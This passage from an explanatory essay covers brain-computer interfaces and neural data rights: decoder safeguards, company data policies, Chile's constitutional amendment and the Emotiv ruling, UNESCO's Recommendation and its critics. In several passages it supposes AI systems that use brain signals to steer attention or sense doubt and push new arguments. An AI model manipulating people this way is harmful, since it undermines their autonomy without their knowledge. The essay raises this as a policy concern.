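- For implants that decode attempted speech, they trained the decoder to treat inner speech as silence. This blocked the inner speech without making attempted speech harder to decode, but they tested it only on recorded data.
- For implants that decode inner speech, the user unlocked the system by thinking of a keyword. In real-time tests with one participant, the system was right 98.75% of the time about whether she had thought of it.

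These results support the neuroethicists' claim that a device can pick up speech the user meant to keep private, but they also show that engineers can guard against this. However, the keyword only stops the system from putting words on the screen. The system still records the user's brain activity, because the software has to keep analysing it to detect the keyword. Whether the keyword protects the user from the manufacturer depends on where the recordings go and who can change the software.

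### Who keeps the data and the device?

Genser, Damianos and Yuste (2024), in *Safeguarding Brain Data*, examined the privacy policies and user agreements of 30 companies that sell neurotechnology to the public. In 29 cases the company appeared to have access to the customer's neural data, with no meaningful limits. The policies were much less clear about what the companies could do with customers' data:

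| | Policy allows or implies it | Policy rules it out | Unclear or not mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing data with third parties | 20 | 1 | 9 |
| Selling data | 2 | 4 | 24 |

Genser and colleagues conclude that 29 of the 30 companies they surveyed can share customers' data and that more than 85% may be able to sell it. Both figures include companies that didn't say whether they could. Including them is a sensible way to warn customers, who have no promise to rely on, but it doesn't show that 26 companies sell brain data. Genser and colleagues reviewed only what the companies wrote and make no claim about what they intend. Still, only 14 of the 30 explicitly gave customers a right to delete their data, and eight had no published policy that covered the device.

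The survey is evidence against Musk's hope that brain links will spread power more widely, because companies in this market have kept most of the power over the data. But the market consists of consumer products such as headsets, which record far less than implants and mostly aren't covered by the stricter rules for medical devices. The market is also growing: the Centre for Future Generations counted 153 consumer neurotechnology companies in 2024, up from 41 ten years earlier.

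Rita Leggett, an Australian woman with severe epilepsy, joined a trial of a brain implant made by the company NeuroVista. It monitored her brain activity and warned her when a seizure was likely, so she could take medication in time. She told the ethicist Frederic Gilbert that she came to feel one with the device. Then NeuroVista ran out of money, and she had to have the implant removed against her wishes.

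Advocates of merging can fairly cite Leggett too. The implant gave her information, she decided what to do with it, and she felt more like herself, not taken over by a machine. Her case also suggests that a person can merge with a device, in the sense that matters to them, without a fast link or a powerful AI. But she could not keep the implant without the company, and when the company failed, she lost part of what she had come to regard as herself.

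Others have kept their implants but lost support for them. Zheng and Meister report that the main makers of electronic retinal implants went out of business, leaving patients with abandoned hardware in their eyes. According to The Intrinsic Perspective's *Neuralink's grand vision isn't scientifically supported*, hundreds of people have useless or failing eye implants.

The proposed right to psychological continuity would cover the forced removal of Leggett's implant, but it would not have provided money to maintain the device. The European Brain Council's *European Charter for the Responsible Development of NeuroTechnologies* (2025) comes closer by asking for lifelong continuity of care for people with such implants. For that care to continue after a company goes bankrupt, money would have to be set aside beforehand, or another manufacturer would need the designs and software to take over.

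### Influence in both directions

Musk presents a high-bandwidth link as a way for people to get more out of their heads, but it would also let a computer take more out, and put more in if the link can stimulate the brain. Zheng and Meister estimate that people can deliberately send only about 10 bits per second. If that is right, much of the extra information on a faster link will be information people did not choose to send. Some of the extra capacity would only help the decoder separate the intended message from noise, but Jiang notes that a better recording could also reveal fatigue, emotion, where a person's attention is, and actions they considered and then dropped.

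The European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies advises the European Commission. In a statement that the Ethics Advice Mechanism published on September 8, 2026, the group warns of AI systems that use brain signals to infer a person's mental state, adapt to it and shape their thinking through "continuous feedback loops". Suppose a headset detects that its wearer is losing interest. An app changes what is on the screen, the headset measures whether the wearer's attention returns, and the app records what worked. After thousands of rounds, the app could become very good at holding that person's attention, without the wearer ever seeing what it had learned.

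The group thinks protecting each person's data is not enough. It wants governments to look at the whole infrastructure, meaning the devices, AI models, cloud services and business practices that collect and use brain data. One reason is the problem Yuste and Goering raised about people who never agreed to share anything. A company can train a model on thousands of volunteers' brain recordings and then use it on somebody else, and privacy law that requires only the volunteers' consent would not cover this.

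ERA Portal Austria's *Experts call for a new approach to Neuro-AI governance* (2026) summarises the group's five recommendations:

1. EU data protection law should define and strengthen protection for neural data and for the inferences that companies draw from them.
2. Developers should build brain foundation models (large AI models trained on brain recordings and adaptable to many tasks) and related systems responsibly.
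3. People should have protection from disproportionate control when others use these data or inferences in decisions with serious consequences.
4. Europe should build its own capacity to govern this infrastructure in the public interest.
5. The EU should check whether its existing rules are fit for the purpose.

The point about inferences is probably the most useful, because an employer does not need a worker's raw brain signals if a company will supply a daily concentration score. "Disproportionate control" is much vaguer, and a court would need to know what counts as proportionate.

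Much of the danger the group describes is still a forecast, including AI that steers someone's thinking through a brain link. The group says many of the capabilities are "unevenly developed", and it asks for rules in proportion to what the technology can do now and could plausibly do later. But patients have already lost implants, or the support for them, because companies failed. Unintended decoding has also happened, though in a laboratory, with volunteers who had agreed to the tests.

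Better design would help, and advocates of merging can reply that it would prevent most of these problems. A read-only link cannot stimulate the brain, and a decoder that runs on the user's own device need not send recordings to a company. Yuste and Goering recommended something similar in 2017. But neither measure would stop the loop in the headset example, because that headset never stimulates the brain and its software could run entirely on the wearer's phone. The user would also need to know the software's goal and be able to change it.

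An objection that is harder to answer is that AI can influence people without a brain link, since chatbots can already persuade them through ordinary conversation. The European group itself compares neuro-AI with language models that shape their users' thoughts and preferences. A company that wants to change people's minds can do so much more cheaply with a chatbot than with a surgical implant. Rules about manipulation by any kind of AI would therefore protect far more people at present than rules about implants.

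Someone who doubts what a chatbot tells them can keep the doubt to themselves. With a brain link, however, a decoder might detect the doubt and let the AI try another argument. Current decoders cannot read a doubt as a sentence, but a rough signal that the person was unconvinced could be enough to prompt a new argument.

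## Do new rights protect the mind? Chile, UNESCO and the critics

Chile was the first country to protect brain activity in its constitution, and its Supreme Court has since ordered a company to delete a customer's brain data. In November 2025, UNESCO's member states agreed on global guidance, and some US states have added neural data to their privacy laws. Critics object that these measures repeat existing law, protect the wrong kind of data or could harm patients.

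### Chile's constitutional amendment

Yuste spoke in January 2018 at Congreso Futuro, a science conference that the Chilean Senate sponsors. A year later he met Senator Guido Girardi, who led the chamber's committee on the future, to explore a constitutional amendment, according to the Neurorights Foundation's *Neurorights in Chile*.

Girardi and four other senators proposed the amendment in October 2020. Their motion, reproduced in Biblioteca del Congreso Nacional de Chile's *Historia de la Ley N° 21.383* (2024), credits Yuste and Goering and lists five new rights that closely match the Foundation's. The prospect of merging with AI was part of the senators' case. They cited Neuralink, which had just shown its implant working in a pig, and wrote that Musk wanted to store memories outside the body and make people more intelligent by implanting AI in the brain.

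The senators also argued that the law holds people responsible for their actions because it assumes they act freely. If a device could make someone act without involving their will, lawmakers would have to rethink the basis of the law.

Belisario, Villavicencio Miranda and Zúñiga Fajuri (2026) report in *Neuroderechos en Chile* that the Senate approved the detailed text of the amendment by 39 votes to none. The Chamber of Deputies approved the proposal in general by 143 votes to none, with one abstention. But legislators found it hard to define words such as "mind" and "thoughts", so they dropped the five rights and settled for a narrower amendment.

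The official text, Diario Oficial's *Ley Núm. 21.383* (2021), adds two sentences to Article 19, number 1, which already protected life and physical and psychological integrity:

1. Scientific and technological development must serve people and respect their life and their physical and psychological integrity.
2. A law will set the requirements, conditions and restrictions for using it on people, and must especially protect brain activity and the information that comes from it.

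Chile's constitutional amendment does not use the word "neurorights" or mention free will, personal identity or AI, although Carey and Ossa (2021), in *Law No. 21,383*, told their law firm's clients that it made Chile the first country to protect neurorights expressly in its constitution. The amendment's second sentence leaves most of the details to a later law, which would have to decide who may use a device on whom and under what conditions.

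### The bill that would fill in the details

Chile's Congress has had a bill for this purpose, number 13.828-19, since 2020, but it has not become law. The Neurorights Foundation lists a law establishing rights to personal identity, free will and mental privacy, which it says lawmakers approved on September 29, 2021. However, Stanford Law School's *Even Chile's Neurorights Leave Inferred Mental Data in a Gray Zone*, which cites the Chamber's records, found that only the Senate had passed the bill. A Chamber committee was still hearing presentations on it in April 2026, and invited Yuste to give his views the following week.

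Belisario and colleagues think the bill is unlikely to advance further, because the president has not renewed its priority status. The April hearings suggest that it still could.

The amendment may have more effect on social media than on brain implants. In July 2026, the same committee gave general approval to three bills to protect children online. According to CNN Chile's *¿Fin a la adicción a las redes sociales?* (2026), the proposals include applying to minors the constitutional duty to protect brain activity.

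### Girardi against Emotiv

Girardi himself brought the first important case, against Emotiv, the San Francisco company that made his wireless EEG headset, the Insight. Cornejo-Plaza, Cippitani and Pasquino describe the dispute in *Chilean Supreme Court ruling on the protection of brain activity*. Girardi had to accept Emotiv's terms to make full use of the headset. Because he did not pay for a "PRO" account, his recordings stayed in the company's cloud and he could not export them. Emotiv also kept brain data for scientific and historical research after users closed their accounts. He argued that the company could sell his data or use them for purposes he had not agreed to, that hackers could steal them, and that someone could identify him from them.

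Emotiv replied that Girardi had given express consent and could withdraw it, and that its research data were anonymous. Law 19.628, Chile's 1999 privacy law, treats data that can't be linked to an identifiable person as statistics and doesn't protect them. An appeals court in Santiago rejected Girardi's claim, and he took it to the Supreme Court.

The Supreme Court ruled for him on August 9, 2023. It held that Emotiv had violated his physical and psychological integrity and his privacy by storing and commercialising his brain data, and it ordered the company to delete everything linked to his use of the headset. It also told the health regulator and the customs service to ensure that the device's sale, use and data handling complied with Chilean law. The regulator had already reported that it had never evaluated the Insight, and customs had reported that it could not find a certificate the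 device required.

The instruction to the health regulator had no obvious effect. In 2024, the regulator concluded that the Insight was not a medical device, because Emotiv sold it for research and personal use, not for diagnosis or treatment. The headset therefore fell outside the regulator's ordinary powers, according to Stanford Law School.

An older law, Law 19.628, would probably have been enough to get Girardi's data deleted, because it already gave people a right to cancel their personal data. Cornejo-Plaza and colleagues think the court could also have read the law's category of "sensitive data" to include brain data, much as European lawyers once did with genetic data. They still consider the law inadequate, because it deals with separate pieces of data and not with what someone can work out by analysing them.

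Emotiv argued in its defence that its research data were anonymous. But the company can delete Girardi's recordings only if it can find them among those data, which would mean they were not really anonymous. The ruling does not solve this problem. Deleting a recording also does not remove what an AI model has already learned from it.

It is also uncertain whether the law covers inferences drawn from brain data. The Insight turns brain signals into performance scores, guesses about facial expressions and "mental commands". The constitution refers to information that comes from brain activity, which is broad enough to include a concentration score, and a court may well read it that way. But the ruling dealt clearly only with stored data, and Stanford Law School points out that no regulator has clear responsibility for the scores and profiles that non-medical devices produce. Someone would have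 to sue, and by then an employer could already have used the score to turn them down.

### UNESCO's Recommendation

UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, wrote the first global standard on neurotechnology. Hervé Chneiweiss, a neuroscientist, and Nita Farahany led the expert group that drafted it, and more than 8,000 people contributed to the consultations, according to CADE Project's *UNESCO adopts first global ethical framework for neurotechnology*. A timeline from Inserm (2026), the French medical research institute, puts the first draft in August 2024. UNESCO then asked governments for written comments, and experts from 80 countries met in May 2025 to work on the text. Member states adopted it in Samarkand that November.

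The Recommendation is not legally binding, so a company cannot break it in the way that Emotiv broke Chilean law. Global Issues' *Mind over machine* (2025) describes it as guidance that governments can base national policies on. Inside Privacy's *UNESCO Adopts First Global Framework on Neurotechnology Ethics* says it is also addressed to companies and research organisations.

The national commissions for UNESCO in Canada, Germany and the United Kingdom published a summary of the Recommendation's provisions in January 2026. The Recommendation covers more kinds of data than the Chilean amendment. It applies to neural data and to any other data that someone can use to infer a mental state, such as eye movements, heart rate and how well the skin conducts electricity. It would therefore cover an employer who inferred stress from smartwatch data, even though the watch never measured the brain.

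Governments should require companies to obtain explicit opt-in consent or have some other legal basis before they collect or share such data, except in life-threatening medical emergencies. Because another legal basis is enough, a government could pass a law that allows collection without consent. Stanford Law School's *Who Owns Digital Thoughts?* (2026) notes that people may not understand or control what software will infer about them, so they may not know what they are agreeing to.

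The rules on work are stricter. Employers may use neurotechnology only after consulting workers and deciding jointly with them. Each worker must opt in and can opt out at any time. Employers should not collect data outside working hours or share them outside the business without the worker's explicit approval. The Recommendation also recognises that workers may feel pressure to accept an officially voluntary device, and it opposes both implicit and explicit coercion.

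Children may use neurotechnology for medical treatment and for other well-tested purposes that serve their interests, such as help with learning difficulties. Healthy children should not use it to improve their performance. Governments should also protect children from addictive brain-controlled games.

The Recommendation discusses AI mainly in connection with manipulation. It says governments should make sure that consumer devices do not manipulate people, especially devices that exploit the brain's dopamine reward system. It also says they should "address" the questions raised by recommender systems, marketing to people while they sleep, and closed-loop environments, such as the headset that learns how to hold its wearer's attention. It does not call for a ban on such headsets, and "address" could mean anything from a public consultation to a criminal penalty.

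### US states and the United Nations

American lawmakers have mostly treated the issue as one of data protection. *Are Technology and the Law on the Same “Wavelength”?* reports that Colorado was the first state to include neural data in the sensitive information protected by its privacy law. California followed, according to The Record's *Neural data privacy an emerging issue as California signs protections into law*. Farahany chairs a committee of the Uniform Law Commission, which drafts model laws for states to adopt. The Record's *What brain privacy will look like in the age of neurotech* says the committee is working on a proposal for how states should regulate neural privacy.

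The UN Secretary-General's report, presented to the General Assembly in October 2026, examines neurotechnology in the justice system and warns that prosecutors could one day use recordings from a gaming headset as evidence. Global Issues' *Could your brain data be used against you?* (2026) quotes its concern about courts treating brain signals as "direct indicators of thoughts, intentions or truthfulness". The report calls for bans on coercive and abusive uses, and for scientific validation and informed consent.

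This worry applies even if decoders are bad at reading minds, because an inaccurate decoder could be worse for a defendant than an accurate one if the jury believed its output.

### Do existing rights already protect the mind?

Bublitz has argued that the Foundation's new rights are poorly defined, and he doubts that neuroscientists should lead the debate. Belisario and colleagues quote his warning not to confuse expertise in neuroscience with expertise in regulation. They think Chile's amendment is redundant because the constitution already protected privacy and existing laws covered biomedical research, consent to medical treatment and sensitive personal data. In their view, technology that reads thoughts threatens the existing right to privacy but does not create a new right, just as a new weapon does not change the right to life. They also see the near-unanimous votes as a sign that Congress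 never had a serious debate.

Girardi replies in his motion that new threats have produced new human rights before. The right to privacy took its modern form in 1890, when the American lawyers Samuel Warren and Louis Brandeis published an article on it. After computers began to process personal data, Germany's Constitutional Court, in a 1983 case about the census, recognised a right to control information about oneself.

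The German example also supports the critics' case, however. The court based the right on human dignity, which the constitution already protected, without waiting for an amendment. Belisario and colleagues recommend this kind of flexible interpretation.

A second reply is that neural data are unusual. In *Mental privacy*, Szoszkiewicz and Yuste write that neurotechnology is eroding the boundary between mental activity and data, and that consumer devices can already infer attention, emotion and inner language. The claim about inner language needs caution, since even the implants in the Stanford study decoded open-ended thought mostly as gibberish.

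The Spanish legal philosopher Pablo de Lora is sceptical that neural data deserve so much concern. In *Neurotecnología, neuroderechos y neurosis de los derechos* (2026), he asks whether such data can be traced to an individual, as DNA can. According to Cornejo-Plaza and colleagues, they usually can't unless someone combines them with other data. But a company that sells a headset generally has the customer's account, and an employer knows which worker is wearing one. Neither needs the brain signal to identify the person, so the comparison with DNA misses much of the risk.

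*Integrating mental privacy within data protection laws* takes a middle position, arguing that countries need specific laws on brain data but not necessarily a new human right. Chile's experience supports this. Five years after the amendment, the country has a constitutional principle and one well-known court victory, but still no clear regulator for a headset that scores its wearer's concentration. An ordinary statute could have created that regulator without amending the constitution.

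### Is neural data the right thing to protect?

The privacy scholar Daniel Solove makes nearly the opposite complaint, that the new laws do too little. In *Rethinking Privacy of the Mind*, Solove (2026) says protecting neural data is necessary but far from sufficient. Many US state laws define neural data too narrowly, covering the central nervous system (the brain and spinal cord) but not the nerves in the rest of the body. A wristband that picked up nerve signals on their way to the fingers could escape such a law, even if it revealed what the wearer was about to type.

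More broadly, Solove argues that AI can learn a great deal about someone's mind without any neural data. A company might infer depression from how a person types, sleeps and shops. If the law is meant to keep the mind private, it makes little sense to protect an imprecise EEG recording but not a much more revealing search history.

UNESCO responds by covering all data that can reveal a mental state. This closes the gap, but almost any personal data can reveal something about a mental state. Applied strictly, the rule would therefore require an opt-in or another legal basis for much of the internet economy. Some people would welcome that, but it would be a general privacy law, and it is hard to see what framing it around neurotechnology would add.

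Some special rules may still be justified, because people cannot filter their brain signals the way they can filter a search query. But the strongest reason to single out neurotechnology is that some devices change brain activity as well as record it, which laws about neural data barely address.

### Could the rules harm patients?

Some critics fear that Chile's pending bill would harm hospital patients. Belisario and colleagues cite Ruiz and others, who objected in 2021 that it would forbid the use of BCIs on patients who cannot consent. A patient who is fully paralysed and cannot speak might need a BCI to communicate. Such a rule would deny that patient the device they would need to give consent.

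The bill's definition of neurotechnology is also so broad that it might cover deep-brain stimulation, electroconvulsive therapy for severe depression and brain monitoring during surgery. Doctors treating a stroke often cannot ask the patient for permission. Joseph Fins, a doctor and ethicist who co-wrote the 2017 commentary with Yuste, has also warned that Chile's reform could hamper care and research.

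This is a serious objection to the bill but a weaker one to the amendment, which does not mention consent and leaves Congress free to write sensible exceptions. UNESCO's exception for life-threatening emergencies would cover the stroke patient, but not the patient who cannot speak, who may be stable for years and so is not in an emergency. A better rule would let a relative or legal guardian consent on the patient's behalf, then require asking the patient directly once the device worked.

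### Would any of this restrain a link that the user wants?

Suppose a healthy woman in Chile pays a company for an implant that connects her brain to an AI. The implant reads her brain activity, infers her mood and stimulates her brain to help her concentrate. She has read and agreed to the terms.

The constitutional amendment would let Congress restrict such a device, but Congress has not yet done so. If she lived in Colorado or California, privacy law would give her neural data extra protection. But it regulates what companies do with data, so it would protect her much less from the stimulation. The Secretary-General's report includes a ban on coercive uses, but it would not apply because nobody coerced her. The report also opposes "abusive" uses, but she might not regard hers as abusive.

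UNESCO's Recommendation does not oppose enhancement for adults. It asks governments to ensure that their enhancement policies do not increase inequality, lead to discrimination or compromise human dignity. Its firmest limits are that healthy children should not get implants to do better at school and that employers should not pressure workers to get them. These limits matter to the argument about merging because they address the pressure to keep up that worried Yuste and Goering.

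The Emotiv ruling may be the strongest restraint on the company. Girardi had also accepted the terms and still won, so a Chilean court will not necessarily treat a customer's agreement as a complete defence. But Girardi wanted to regain control of his data, whereas the woman would have to become unhappy with her link before she sued, and a device that can change her mood might prevent that.

She might also come to harm without anyone breaking the terms. López Silva, another critic of the Chilean bill whom Belisario and colleagues discuss, asks what the law should do when someone gives informed consent to a change in their brain and then suffers severe psychological damage. Under a rule that depends only on consent, her signature would settle the matter. To protect her afterwards, the law would need to let her withdraw at any time, require the company to make withdrawal medically safe, and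 have someone other than the company check what the AI was doing to her.
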